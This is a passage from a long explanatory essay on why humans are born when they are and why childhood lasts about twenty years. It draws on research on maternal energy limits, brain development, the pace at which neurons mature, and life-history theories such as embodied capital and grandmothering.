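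In the same analysis, Cordey, Webb and Haeusler calculated that a fetus would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at week 40 for its needs to exceed all the extra energy available to a mother with a ceiling of 2.1. The average birth weight in the studies was 3.35 kilograms. The 4.9-kilogram threshold is high because it counts all the extra energy as available to the fetus, although some goes to the mother's own growing tissues. If her other needs stay at their week-36 level, as in the calculation above, a baby of about 4.1 kilograms would bring her to the ceiling. That is still much heavier than average, so most women seem to give birth before reaching even the lower ceiling.

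### The cost of pregnancy and breastfeeding

Very little of the energy that pregnancy uses ends up in the baby. Biologists at Monash University compared 81 species, from microscopic rotifers to humans, and estimated that a human pregnancy takes almost 50,000 kilocalories (The New York Times, 2024). According to SciTechDaily, about 96% of the energy in a human pregnancy is indirect, meaning that the mother uses it to produce and carry the baby. Spread evenly over 280 days, 50,000 kilocalories is about 180 a day. The British women needed roughly 110,000 extra kilocalories in total, including the fat they stored. Neither total can show a limit, because the hypothesis concerns how much energy a mother can supply per day, not over the whole pregnancy.

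Breastfeeding is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because it takes more energy per day than late pregnancy. Burkart and colleagues accept that maternal energy limits pregnancy, but they note that mothers reach their highest sustained scope while breastfeeding. Five months after giving birth, the 12 Dutch women had a scope of about 2.1, well above their level at week 34 of pregnancy. If they could sustain that while breastfeeding, they were probably not at their limit before the birth.

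Dunsworth and colleagues see no conflict here, because in their data mothers use energy at about twice their basal rate through the first months of nursing, and never at more than 2.1 times it. In their view, late pregnancy and breastfeeding are close to the same limit. A nursing mother might also use more energy without absorbing more food by drawing on fat she stored during pregnancy. This could cover a small difference, but the Dutch women would have had to lose about 1.3 kilograms of fat a month to cover theirs. *Take it to the limit* reports that women can meet the energy needs of breastfeeding mainly by eating more.

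Another reply, based on Ellison's version, is that the placenta limits how much energy the fetus gets, even if the mother has energy to spare. But some mothers carry twins, and in exceptional cases a single fetus has reached 10 kilograms, so the placenta can evidently deliver much more than an average baby needs. Twins tend to be born early, as we would expect if energy were the limit, but a more crowded womb could also cause this.

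### What comparisons across species can show

Larger mammals have longer pregnancies and larger newborns, and Dunsworth and colleagues treat a mother's body size as a proxy for the energy she can supply. But larger mothers also tend to have larger brains and wider birth canals, and their young develop more slowly. Any of these could affect when birth happens. Even a perfect correlation between species would not show what starts labor in an individual.

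*An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* reports that most of the marked shifts in the length of bat pregnancies were toward shorter ones, which fits the high energy demands of flight. But the weight of a fetus may also be a problem for a flying mother, so energy may not be the only reason.

A limit on the mother's energy restricts the size and growth rate of the fetus more directly than it restricts the length of pregnancy. Orangutans use less energy per day than humans but have an even longer pregnancy for their size. Their newborns are much smaller than ours, so a fetus can stay in the womb longer if it grows slowly enough. To explain why human babies are not born later, the hypothesis also has to explain why the human fetus did not evolve to grow more slowly.

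A better test would measure whether other mammals give birth close to their metabolic ceilings. Dunsworth told Knowable Magazine that she was measuring pregnant and nursing marmosets, a type of small monkey, and hoped to do the same with apes. If chimpanzees gave birth well below their ceiling, a metabolic limit could not be the general explanation for when primates give birth.

### Whether both limits can apply

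Burkart and colleagues think that the birth canal and the mother's energy both prevent later birth. At any one time, only the stricter limit determines how long pregnancy can last. If a mother could supply enough energy for ten months but the baby's head would fit through the canal for only nine, extra energy would not lengthen pregnancy, and if the figures were reversed, a wider canal would not lengthen it either.

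Natural selection might bring the two limits together, though. If the mother's energy budget kept newborns small, a canal much wider than their heads would weaken the pelvic floor without much benefit, so selection would favor a narrower one. If the canal kept newborns small, mothers would gain little from being able to support a much larger fetus. Once the two limits were close, pregnancy could lengthen only if both changed. Thurber and colleagues similarly expect organs to evolve toward a common limit, because extra capacity in one is of little use without extra capacity in the others.

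Dunsworth and colleagues think that the pelvis adapted to the size of the baby's head, not the other way around, so they have to explain why it did not adapt well enough to make birth easy. They suggest, among other explanations, that a wider pelvis might cause prolapse or injury. They acknowledge that this would be a mechanism like the obstetric dilemma, acting in addition to the energy limit.

The evidence that mothers are at their metabolic limit at nine months is weak, but rejecting that claim would not show that the birth canal causes early birth. Labor could follow a biological clock that evolution set for several reasons, including the mother's energy limit and the size of her birth canal. For the argument about childhood, the choice between the two hypotheses matters less than the fact that both attribute the timing of birth to a limit of the mother's body.

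## Why the brain takes two decades to mature

Growing up takes about twenty years. If human babies are born two months early by the standard of other apes, early birth accounts for less than 1% of that time. Portmann's estimate of a full year would raise the share to 5%. The argument's third premise, that long childhood follows from early birth, must also account for the remaining years.

A later birth would move some of this development into the womb but would not remove any of it. The table shows how far a few steps would shift if pregnancy lasted a year longer. The ages in the first three rows come from *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*. Synapses are the connections through which neurons signal to each other.

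| Step in brain development | Usual age | Age if birth came a year later |
|---|---|---|
| The density of synapses peaks | 2 to 3 years | 1 to 2 years |
| The brain reaches adult volume | about 6 years | about 5 years |
| Fast myelination ends | about 10 years | about 9 years |
| The wiring of the front of the brain settles | the twenties | a year sooner |

The subtraction assumes that the brain develops on a schedule that starts at conception and stays the same whether birth comes earlier or later. Premature babies provide a natural test of this. A baby born two months early usually sits and walks about two months later than other babies, counting from birth, which is why pediatricians count a premature child's age from the due date for the first couple of years. But development also depends on experience. A baby kept in the womb for another year would miss a year of looking at faces and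 hearing clear speech, though that seems more likely to prolong growing up than to shorten it.

Frémondière and colleagues argue that tight births made prolonged brain growth after birth necessary. By the round figures used earlier, the human brain gains 975 grams after birth. If human babies were born with the same share of their adult brain size as chimpanzees, 195 of those grams would grow before birth. The other 780 grams, twice the weight of an adult chimpanzee brain, would still have to grow afterwards.

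Chimpanzees also take more than a decade to grow up. If a person in their mid-thirties corresponds to a chimpanzee in its mid-twenties, humans develop about 40% more slowly overall. At a chimpanzee's pace, the twenty years humans take to grow up would be about fourteen, or ten going by the markers that humans take twice as long to reach. So half or more of human childhood comes from a slow pace we share with other apes, and only the remaining six to ten years need a specifically human explanation.

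### What happens after birth

The cortex has nearly all its neurons before birth, and most of its later development is wiring. Neurons grow branches and form many more synapses than an adult brain keeps. The brain then loses the surplus in a process called pruning, and experience influences which synapses remain. Myelination overlaps with both processes and goes on longest.

The ages in the table are averages, and brain regions differ. In the visual cortex, synapse density peaks around the first birthday or earlier. In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and self-control, it peaks a year or more later, and pruning continues into the twenties. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, also keeps producing a few new neurons. Charvet and colleagues infer from the pattern in other species that this production falls to barely detectable levels by adolescence.

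The brain reaches nearly its full size by the age of six, so growth in size cannot explain the other fourteen years it takes to mature.

Macaques go through the same steps much faster, and their synapses are densest within a few months of birth. According to Charvet and colleagues, humans and macaques reach the same developmental events at similar ages until about 40 days after conception, and the gap widens from then on. The human slowdown begins in the first months of pregnancy, when the head is still far too small to have trouble fitting through the birth canal. Comparisons with chimpanzees, which are based on few brains, suggest that chimpanzee synapses also peak well after birth and that the two species differ more clearly in myelination, which is largely complete in chimpanzees by sexual maturity but continues for years longer in humans.

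### Larger brains

A larger brain might simply take longer to build. In the event-scale equations, replacing a chimpanzee-sized brain with a human-sized one delays the latest events, at about two years of age, by 37%, close to the overall difference of 40%. But the equations describe a correlation, so they don't show that the larger brain causes the delay.

It is less clear how size would cause the delay. Making more neurons takes longer, and Charvet and colleagues attribute the large number of neurons in the primate cortex to a longer period of production. However, humans finish producing these neurons about three months before birth. The neurons then all grow at the same time, so a brain with twice as many has twice as much wiring to do but also twice as many cells to do it. Longer distances between regions might slow development, though hardly by years. An elephant's brain is more than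 three times as heavy as ours, yet elephants commonly have their first calf in their early or mid teens.

If brain size physically limited the pace of maturation, people with unusually small brains should mature sooner, and single neurons grown in a dish should mature at the same rate whichever species they come from. Cell biologists have tested the second prediction and found that it fails, because human neurons mature slowly even on their own. Large brains and slow development may still go together because selection slowed the cells of large-brained species, but the slow pace would then have evolved rather than been imposed by brain size.

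### The energy a child's brain uses

Anthropologists have long suspected that children grow slowly because their brains use so much energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) compares the brain's total glucose use with how fast the body gains weight at each age from birth to adulthood. The researchers calculated glucose use by combining existing PET scans, which show how quickly tissue takes up glucose, with MRI scans, which show the brain's volume. The glucose data came from 36 people, according to the news agency Kazinform.

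| Share of energy that goes to the brain | At birth | At the childhood peak |
|---|---|---|
| Resting metabolism, males | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Resting metabolism, females | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy, males | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Total daily energy, females | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The adult brain uses 20% to 25% of resting metabolism. Kuzawa and colleagues found that the brain's share rises for several years after birth, and that weight gain slows in proportion. The brain's demand peaks at about the age when the body grows slowest, then falls, and growth speeds up again until puberty. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites older estimates of 87% in newborns and 44% at the age of five, which had led researchers to think the share was highest at birth and then fell.

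In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), Kuzawa concludes that children's bodies "can't afford to grow faster" while the brain takes so much. As an illustration, the release notes that a young child's age is hard to guess from size but easier to guess from speech and behavior.

Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) later found the same pattern by another method. In *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, they used MRI to measure blood flow to the brain, which closely follows the brain's energy use, in 82 people from the Chicago area. Among the 42 who were 12 or younger, blood flow peaked at 5.6 years, and body mass index (weight relative to height) was lowest at 4.9. They estimated that the brain uses 143 grams of glucose a day at the peak. Kuzawa's team had found 146 grams for girls and 167 for boys, at 5.2 years. These amounts equal roughly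 550 to 630 kilocalories a day, about twice what an adult's brain uses.

However, the trade-off did not appear among individual children. Once Aronoff and colleagues accounted for age, children with more blood flow to the brain did not have a lower body mass index. Two curves that mirror each other over the same years may have separate causes, and measuring 42 children once each cannot rule that out. The children aged five and under were also sedated or under anesthesia, which can change blood flow, and the estimated peak comes just after that age.

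Slow growth saves little energy directly. A four-year-old gains about two kilograms a year, or 5.5 grams a day. At the 5.7 kilocalories per gram used above for a fetus, growing twice as fast would take about 30 more kilocalories a day, whereas the child's brain uses some 300 more a day than an adult's. Most of the saving must come from staying small for years, since a small body takes less energy to maintain, and from moving about less. William Leonard, another member of Kuzawa's team, also mentions this reduced movement.

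Researchers also disagree about what the energy is for. Kuzawa links the peak to the number of synapses, which he says is highest at the same age, but in the first table synapse density peaks two or three years earlier. *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies* describes a plateau in glucose use from age three or four until nine, when pruning is well under way. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* could reconcile these findings. Energy use per synapse is fairly constant in most of its data, but in parts of the human cortex it is two to three times the usual level between the ages of three and a half and the early teens. A child's brain may use so much energy because its synapses are unusually active as well as numerous.

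Some of the glucose may not provide energy. A child's brain uses twice as much glucose as an adult's, but at age six it uses only about 25% more oxygen, so it seems to take up more glucose than it burns. It could be turning the excess into new tissue. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate* disputes that there is much of an excess. If the excess is large, glucose figures overstate the brain's share of the energy budget.

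Even if the trade-off is real, it explains why the brain delays the body's growth, but not why the brain itself takes so long to mature. Energy could slow the brain too, because fitting the same wiring into fewer years would raise its peak energy demand, which already takes two-thirds of resting metabolism. But the brain's demand falls for most of the time between the ages of five and twenty, so its maturation should become easier to fuel during those years.

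A family can provide only so much food, but natural selection can divide that limited energy in different ways. *A model for brain life history evolution* presents a mathematical model of individuals who need skill to get food. In the model, selection favors a brain large enough to support those skills, and the main stages of human life follow from how energy is divided between tissues. Harvard FAS reports a similar view from Kuzawa, that children's learning came to require more energy as humans evolved, and that this slowed growth and delayed maturity. In both accounts, the shortage of energy matters because the brain uses energy for something useful, whether skills for getting food or learning.

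Comparing children who have more and less to eat could show how strict the energy limit is. Aronoff and colleagues note that children in poor and undernourished populations reach their leanest age later, and they ask whether the brain's peak comes later too. If it does, a shortage of energy can slow the brain's development. If well-fed children's brains keep to the usual timetable however much they eat, something other than the energy supply sets that timetable.

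### Timing inside the cell

Researchers can turn human stem cells into cortical neurons and watch them mature in a dish. Neither birth nor a mother's food supply constrains these cells, yet they mature at a human pace, even inside another animal. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024) cites transplants in which human neurons took nine months to develop adult shapes and connections in a mouse's brain. Mouse neurons grown from stem cells took four weeks.

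Mice are a distant comparison, but *Old enough to be a model?*, a 2026 review, reports that human neurons also mature more slowly than those of chimpanzees and bonobos. This is the best evidence against the third premise, because part of the difference between humans and other apes persists without a pelvis, pregnancy or birth.

One cause is that mitochondria, the structures in which cells use oxygen to release energy from food, mature slowly in human neurons. Iwata, Casimir and colleagues (2023), in *Mitochondria metabolism sets the species-specific tempo of neuronal development*, marked neurons as they formed so they could compare human and mouse cells of the same age. Mitochondria took three to four weeks to mature in mouse neurons and several months in human ones. At about two weeks old, mouse neurons could use more than ten times as much oxygen as human neurons.

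The team then sped up the human neurons' development by blocking an enzyme that diverts fuel from the mitochondria and supplying fatty acids as extra fuel. At 24 days old, the treated neurons had branches like those of untreated neurons at 58 days, and their synapses sent stronger and more frequent signals. In mouse neurons, drugs that hindered the mitochondria slowed branch growth. The researchers also altered a gene in human neurons to increase mitochondrial activity, then transplanted the neurons into newborn mice. Four weeks later, the neurons' branches looked as they normally would after two to three months.

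The treatments closed only part of the gap. Treated human neurons at 24 days still had fewer synapses than mouse neurons at 13 days. In a review, Casimir describes mitochondria as a cellular "hourglass" that works alongside several other mechanisms.

Ciceri and colleagues looked for genes that might be holding human neurons back from maturing. They chose 21 genes whose activity falls steadily as neurons mature, and disabled them one at a time in young human neurons. Eighteen of these genes affect how cells package their DNA with proteins and chemical marks, which control which genes a cell can use. Biologists call this kind of control epigenetic. Disabling 12 of the 21 genes soon gave the neurons stronger bursts of electrical activity, like those of more mature cells. The same set of genes also becomes less active in the mouse cortex, but sooner.

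Briefly blocking a few packaging proteins in the precursor cells that give rise to neurons also made the resulting neurons mature early, even though the drug was gone by then. At least part of the pace of maturation is therefore set before a neuron exists, which for most of the cortex means months before birth.

Newer work supports both mechanisms. *Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* searched a large set of compounds for ones that speed up maturation, combined the best into one treatment, and likewise concluded that an epigenetic program slows the maturation of young neurons. *Microglia Mitochondria Support Neuronal Maturation via Metabolic and Transcriptional Reprogramming* (2026) added mitochondria from the brain's immune cells to human neurons, and within a week the neurons were using much more oxygen.

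Iwata and colleagues list genes found only in humans among the other likely causes. The best-known candidates are extra copies of the gene SRGAP2, which human ancestors acquired after their line split from that of chimpanzees. The original gene helps synapses mature. The copies are incomplete, and their protein interferes with the original's, so synapses mature more slowly.

### Whether human neurons could mature faster

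If human childhood is long because cells cannot work any faster, an emulation could drop the delay. But the delay may have a use if evolution set the schedule, and an emulation might then lose something by dropping it.

Human cells are slower than mouse cells. *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* reports that human proteins last about twice as long as mouse proteins and that human cells take longer to divide. A general slowness should delay every stage of development by about the same factor, but Ciceri and colleagues estimate that the early embryo develops two to three times more slowly in humans than in mice, while neurons mature about ten times more slowly. Something else therefore slows human neurons by a further factor of three to five.

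The experiments also show that the neurons can mature faster than they normally do, since disabling a single gene makes them mature weeks early. The pace may also vary in living children, as Aronoff and colleagues cite evidence that early hardship may speed up brain maturation. These findings favor an evolved schedule over a strict physical limit, but only for the part of the delay that researchers have managed to remove.

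Selection might have favored a slow metabolism because it preserves neurons, with slow maturation as a side effect rather than an adaptation for learning. A human neuron may have to last eighty years, compared with two or three for a mouse neuron. Iwata and colleagues found signs of less oxidative stress, the chemical damage that comes with using oxygen, in human neurons than in mouse ones. The treated neurons did not die in greater numbers, but the experiments lasted only weeks, so they don't rule out harm over decades.

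Several kinds of evidence could separate these possibilities. If neurons made to mature faster also wore out early, that would suggest that slow maturation helps them last. Signs of selection on the timing genes in humans but not in other apes would suggest that slowness was itself useful. And if the regions that mature latest also had the strongest epigenetic brakes, a general need to protect cells would be a poor explanation, because neurons in every region have to last equally long.

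### From a faster neuron to a faster brain

A neuron that matures early in a dish has longer branches, more synapses and stronger signals, but these traits are not learning, and a cell culture has nothing to learn. Iwata and colleagues examined only the shape of the transplanted neurons in the mouse's brain, not whether they worked properly.

If a drug made the whole brain mature ten times as fast, fifteen years of pruning and myelination would take eighteen months, but the child would still hear speech and experience events at the usual rate. The brain would therefore settle its wiring after a tenth of the usual experience. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the fifteen years the child needs for learning and how much is only the time slow cells take to mature. Experiments on isolated neurons cannot distinguish the two.

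The brain's visual and auditory regions normally mature before the prefrontal cortex, which therefore develops with fairly stable signals from them. A treatment that acted on all neurons alike might also make these regions mature at the same time. Nobody has measured whether the effects would be good, bad or negligible.

A better test would change the pace of maturation in a whole animal. The metabolic treatment also sped up mouse neurons, though less than human ones, and other drugs slowed them. Iwata and colleagues suggest using such tools to study how slow maturation affects the brain's function and its ability to change. If mice whose cortex matured faster learned as well as ordinary mice from the same amount of experience per day, slow maturation would seem less necessary, at least for what a mouse has to learn.

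## Whether natural selection lengthened childhood for learning

A child who takes longer to grow up is more likely to die before having children. Natural selection should therefore shorten childhood unless the extra years bring a benefit that outweighs this risk. Many anthropologists think the benefit is learning. If they are right, the third premise is wrong, because childhood became long for a reason unrelated to birth.

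### Childhood as an investment

The best-known version of this idea comes from Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*. They argue that human ancestors came to depend on foods that are rich in energy but hard to get, such as meat, roots and nuts. Getting them takes strength and years of practice. Children produce little and live on what adults bring them, but as skilled adults they produce far more than they eat. During childhood, they build up embodied capital, which includes strength, coordination, immune defenses, knowledge and social ties. The term adapts the idea from economics that students give up wages now to earn more later.

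Human and chimpanzee diets differ as this theory requires. On average, people in ten foraging societies got 60% of their calories from hunting, 32% from foods they had to dig up, crack open or otherwise extract, and 8% from foods they could simply pick. Chimpanzees spent about 95% of their feeding time on foods they could simply pick.

Kaplan and colleagues compared how much food people of different ages brought in, using records from the Ache of Paraguay, the Hiwi of Venezuela and the Hadza of Tanzania. In none of these societies did children produce as much as they ate before their mid to late teens. By age 15, they had eaten more than 25% of the food they could expect to eat in their lives but produced less than 5% of what they could expect to produce. Young chimpanzees feed themselves once they are weaned, so they produce about as much as they eat for the rest of their lives.

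| | Foragers | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving to age 15 | 60% | 35% |
| Further years of life expected at 15 | 39 | 15 |
| Mother's age at first birth | 19.7 years | 14.3 years |
| Time between births, if the first child survives | 41 months | 67 months |
| Lowest yearly risk of death at any age | 1% | 3.5% |

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows the trade-off. Let t be the number of years a person spends growing and learning after infancy, m the yearly risk of death, and P the amount an adult can produce per year after t years of preparation. The chance of reaching adulthood is e^(−m × t), and an adult can expect to live another 1 ÷ m years. Then:

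- expected lifetime production = e^(−m × t) × P ÷ m

Another year of preparation increases P but reduces the chance of living to use it. Lifetime production is highest when the two effects balance:

- percentage increase in P from one more year = yearly risk of death

At the chimpanzee risk of death, 3.5% a year, another year of childhood is worthwhile only if it increases adult production by more than 3.5%. At the forager risk of 1%, an increase of just over 1% is enough. In an invented example, each additional year increases production by 20% divided by the number of years already spent, or 4% after five years, 2% after ten and 1% after twenty. The best length of preparation is then about 6 years at the chimpanzee risk and 20 years at the forager risk. If preparation were twice as valuable, the chimpanzee figure would rise to about 11 years.

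In this equation, a lower risk of death lengthens childhood even if there is nothing new to learn. P increases with preparation of any kind, so a bigger body counts as much as better knowledge.

In the full model, people can also use energy to stay alive, which is more worthwhile when their most productive years come late. Long childhoods and long lives therefore evolve together. Kaplan and colleagues think the new diet also lowered the risk of death directly, because hunters share the meat of large animals with people who are sick or injured.

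### Skills that improve after the body stops growing

If learning matters, returns from the hardest foods should keep rising after people reach adult size. The Ache and Hiwi records show this pattern.

| Food | People | Age at which returns peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Ache of both sexes | mid to late teens |
| Palm hearts | Ache of both sexes | about 20 |
| Honey and palm starch | Ache | late 20s |
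| Game | Ache and Hiwi men | early to mid-30s |
| Roots | Hiwi women | 35 to 45 |

A 20-year-old Ache man gets 25% as much meat per hour of hunting as a man at his peak. In an experiment, Ache women and girls felled palm trees, cut out the hearts and extracted starch from the trunks. The girls were slower partly because they were weaker, and partly because they could not tell whether a tree would fall or catch in its neighbors and did not know where to cut.

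These late peaks are also a problem for the theory. Ache men do not wait until 35 to have children, and if a man can keep learning while he raises a family, the need to learn does not explain why he could not have started one at 15. Only learning that has to come before parenthood can explain the delay. Kaplan and colleagues could answer that the early stages have to come first because a beginner's returns are too poor to feed a family during the years he needs to practice. That is plausible, but a curve of returns by age cannot show how much of a hunter's skill at 35 depends on what he did before 15.

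A more direct test is to study people who missed some foraging practice. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) reports that the anthropologists Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe did this with the Hadza, some of whom had spent time at boarding school instead of foraging. Time at school did not lower the rate at which people collected food in an experimental foraging task.

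Kaplan and colleagues report that foragers who grew up in settled communities can often collect fruit and other plants as well as older people raised in the bush. This is evidence against the idea that foragers need every year of practice, but it may not apply to the hardest skills, such as hunting. Most young Ache men who grew up on reservations hunt much less successfully with traditional weapons than older men raised in the forest. But the older men have also had more years to practice, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of upbringing and age.

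The equation also predicts that missing some years of preparation lowers adult production only slightly. When childhood is the optimal length, its final year adds only about 1% to adult production. In the invented example, someone who missed five of twenty years of preparation would produce about 6% less as an adult. A field test would need many participants to detect such a difference, so finding no effect of boarding school does not rule out the theory.

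### Easy and hard foods in 28 societies

Pretelli and colleagues tested whether children improve more slowly at foraging for foods that are harder to get. They combined 714 records of foraging by people aged 20 or younger, from 28 societies. They classed game and tubers as hard because getting them takes more strength and knowledge, and fruit, fish and shellfish as easier. Averaged over all foods, children produced about 20% as much at age five as at age 20, and about 50% as much at age ten.

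Their statistical model first estimates how skill grows with age, then how much each food depends on skill:

- returns are proportional to skill^η

The exponent η measures how strongly the returns from a food depend on skill. A child with half an adult's skill would get 71% of an adult's returns if η were 0.5, but only 25% if it were 2. In the model, η had an 89% probability of being higher for tubers than for fruit, and an 86% probability of being higher for game than for fruit. Returns from fruit rose quickly and leveled off by adolescence, while returns from tubers and game were still rising at age 20.

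The results fit the theory, but "skill" in this model includes height and strength as well as knowledge. Tubers lie deep in hard ground, so children would take longer to get good at digging them up even if there were nothing to learn. Most of the original studies covered only one kind of food, so differences between foods are hard to separate from differences between studies.

Studies that separate the effects of size and knowledge have mixed results. Among the Martu of Australia, walking speed is a good predictor of how well children hunt goanna lizards. Among the Meriam, who live on an island in the Torres Strait, Rebecca and Douglas Bird found that returns from seafood that takes more thought to collect did not rise more slowly with age than returns from other seafood. Among Tsimane hunters in Bolivia, however, the knowledge needed to find animals had the largest effect on returns. Success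 in hunting large game also tends to peak several years after strength does, and growth cannot explain this delay. The case for learning is therefore strongest for hunting and weak for much of what children collect.

### Helpless babies and clever parents

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, suggest that intelligence is a consequence of caring for infants, through a feedback loop. In this account, helpless infants need intelligent parents, intelligent parents have large brains, and children who will have large brains must be born earlier, which makes them more helpless. Unlike the embodied-capital theory, this account depends on early birth, so it would support part of the argument about the pelvis.

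Their model has three equations:

1. A child's head grows quickly at first, then levels off at its adult size. At any given age, a child with a larger adult size has a larger head.
2. The chance of surviving birth falls as the head gets larger. It is 50% for a head with a radius of 5.48 centimeters, typical of newborns, and 27% if the radius is one centimeter more.
3. The chance of surviving childhood falls with the time left until maturity and rises with the parents' intelligence. Doubling intelligence halves the death rate.

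They then simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations. Children inherited the average of their parents' brain size, intelligence and time of birth, with random mutations. Mutations that enlarged the brain usually raised intelligence too. Populations that started with large brains and early births evolved even larger brains and earlier births, while the others evolved smaller brains and later births. The loop can therefore accelerate an existing trend, but something else has to start it.

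Piantadosi and Kidd tested their explanation by comparing 23 groups of closely related nonhuman primates. Groups that weaned their young later scored higher on a combined measure of intelligence (rank correlation 0.62), and the relationship remained after they accounted for brain size and shared ancestry. But weaning age measures how long the young depend on milk, not how helpless they are at birth. Kaplan's theory also predicts that intelligent primates will have a long period of dependence, so the correlation cannot show which explanation is right.

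In *Thank Your Intelligent Mother for Your Big Brain*, Dunsworth (2016) points out that humans do not fit the pattern, because foragers wean their children at two and a half to three years, which is early for an ape of our size. She also considers the claim that intelligence matters especially for human parents an untested assumption. Piantadosi and Kidd cite lower child mortality among better-educated mothers, but education is not the same as inherited intelligence, and families with educated mothers differ in many other ways. In Scientific American's *Does a Newborn's Helplessness Hold the Key to Human Smarts?*, the anthropologist Wenda Trevathan similarly objects that the model oversimplifies how parents' intelligence affects infant survival.

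The link between brain size and the time of birth is a more serious weakness. Piantadosi and Kidd say that either the pelvis or the mother's metabolism could limit size at birth. If neither does, a larger adult brain no longer forces an earlier birth, and the feedback loop fails. Their model also predicts that pregnancy gets shorter as larger brains evolve, but estimates by Gómez-Robles and colleagues suggest that it got longer in the human line. A weaker loop could still work without any limit at birth. Large brains develop slowly, so the infants of large-brained parents might need more care because they take longer to mature.

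Even if the loop is real, it does not explain a childhood of twenty years. In the model, children mature when their heads reach 99% of adult size. With the published growth figures, this happens about 20 months after conception, whatever the adult head size. A baby born at nine months would therefore be mature before its first birthday. Only an earlier birth can lengthen childhood in this model, and it adds only months.

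### Long lives and help from others

Childhood might also be long because adults live long. Across primates, species with longer adult lives mature later. A lower risk of death makes it safer to delay having children, as in the equation above, and growing a larger body can make the delay worthwhile even without any learning. Children would then learn during these years because they have the time.

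The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues attribute humans' long lives to help from grandmothers. According to their hypothesis, as Hawkes (2013) describes it in *Primate Sociality to Human Cooperation*, a changing climate left some human ancestors in places where newly weaned children could not feed themselves. Older women whose fertility was ending could help feed these grandchildren, and their daughters could then have another baby sooner. Women who stayed healthy longer could help more descendants, so selection favored longer lives.

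Hawkes reports a simulation by Peter Kim and colleagues that starts with a population of apelike animals in which grandmothers make up fewer than 1% of those caring for the young. Each grandmother can look after only one child at a time, who must be at least two years old but need not be a relative. Even this small amount of help lengthens lives into the human range, and children also depend on others for longer and mature later. The model leaves out learning, but one of its assumptions is that longer lives lead to later maturity. It therefore shows that grandmothers could have lengthened human lives, but not that longer lives were enough to lengthen childhood.

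Kaplan and colleagues object that grandmothers do not provide enough food. Ache and Hiwi women past childbearing bring in less than half as much food as adult men. Hawkes replies that men often hunt for the group instead of feeding their own families. The dispute is unresolved, but it matters more for why people live long than for why they grow up slowly.

Children's slow growth is a stronger objection to the view that late maturity is beneficial mainly because it produces a larger body. If that view were right, children should use the time to grow. Between the ages of five and ten, forager children grow at about half the usual primate rate for their weight and gain less weight per year than young chimpanzees. Learning would explain why children stay small for so long, but so would the energy demands of the brain.

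Help with childcare is also central to the account of Burkart and colleagues. In their account, cooperative breeding, in which individuals other than the mother regularly help to raise the young, came before large brains. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* says that these helpers provide about half of human childcare after early infancy, whereas ape mothers do almost all of it.

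Burkart and colleagues argue that large brains endanger a species because they slow reproduction. Large-brained primates have their first young later and wait longer between births, and their longer lives only partly make up for this. Without help from others, a primate with a brain larger than about 665 cubic centimeters, little more than half the size of a woman's brain, could not reproduce fast enough to avoid extinction. Human ancestors could evolve brains above this limit because help allowed mothers to wean early and have another child before the last one was independent.

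On this account, childhood is long because large brains develop slowly, and shared care made it possible to support children through the delay. Shared care alone does not lengthen childhood very much, since marmosets and tamarins also raise their young cooperatively but grow up quickly. The account also leaves unexplained why large brains were beneficial, and learning is an obvious candidate. It therefore differs from the embodied-capital theory mainly in what came first.

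Burkart and colleagues reject one version of the learning hypothesis, that selection favored earlier birth so that babies could start learning sooner. They cite a study of 1.2 million Danish children in which those born prematurely had lower school grades at 15 and 16, even after the researchers accounted for illness and family background. IQ scores for 227,403 of the boys at 18 showed the same trend. This is good evidence that being born much earlier does harm, but weaker evidence about the normal time of birth. If selection had already moved birth to the best time for learning, even earlier birth would still be harmful. The finding also concerns when learning starts, so it has little bearing on whether learning should go on for twenty years.

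Natural selection may also have favored a long childhood because children help their families. *Socioecology shapes child and adolescent time allocation* describes this view, in which children do work that suits their size in exchange for food that adults are better at getting, and their help lets their mothers have more children. Pretelli and colleagues note that some children can contribute a great deal, and one six-year-old Hadza child reportedly collected 7,000 kilocalories of figs in a day. But young children are not usually this productive, since they depend on adults for food until their teens. Helping probably makes a long childhood less of a burden on the family, whatever first made it long.

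### Why present usefulness does not settle the matter

Children clearly use childhood to learn now, but a long childhood, like the skull seams that Darwin described, could have arisen for another reason and become useful later. In either case, a forager who skipped ten years of childhood would now be worse at finding food. The field tests mostly measure this current benefit, so even a perfect result could not show why childhood became long.

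The order of events could help distinguish the two explanations. If childhood began as a by-product of long life, it should have lengthened before people depended on foods that take years of practice to get. If selection lengthened it for learning, dependence on those foods should have come first or increased as childhood lengthened. Hawkes, writing about human sociability, notes that natural selection "is blind to future consequences", so benefits that appeared later cannot explain how a trait first evolved, though they can explain why it persisted or, in the case of childhood, grew longer still.

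The fossil record is not yet detailed enough to show whether natural selection lengthened childhood for learning. Kaplan and colleagues describe early *Homo* as having both a larger brain and a somewhat longer period of development, based on when its teeth came through. Burkart and colleagues cite dental evidence that early weaning and shared care came before the large brains of modern humans. Neither finding shows whether childhood lengthened before or after foraging became difficult.

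Comparing living species could also help distinguish the two explanations. On the by-product view, the length of the juvenile period should depend on adult lifespan, and diet should make no further difference. If learning lengthened childhood, species whose food is hard to get should mature later than their lifespan predicts. Kaplan and colleagues report that primates that eat more fruit and range more widely mature later for their body weight. But those species also live longer, so this result fits both explanations.

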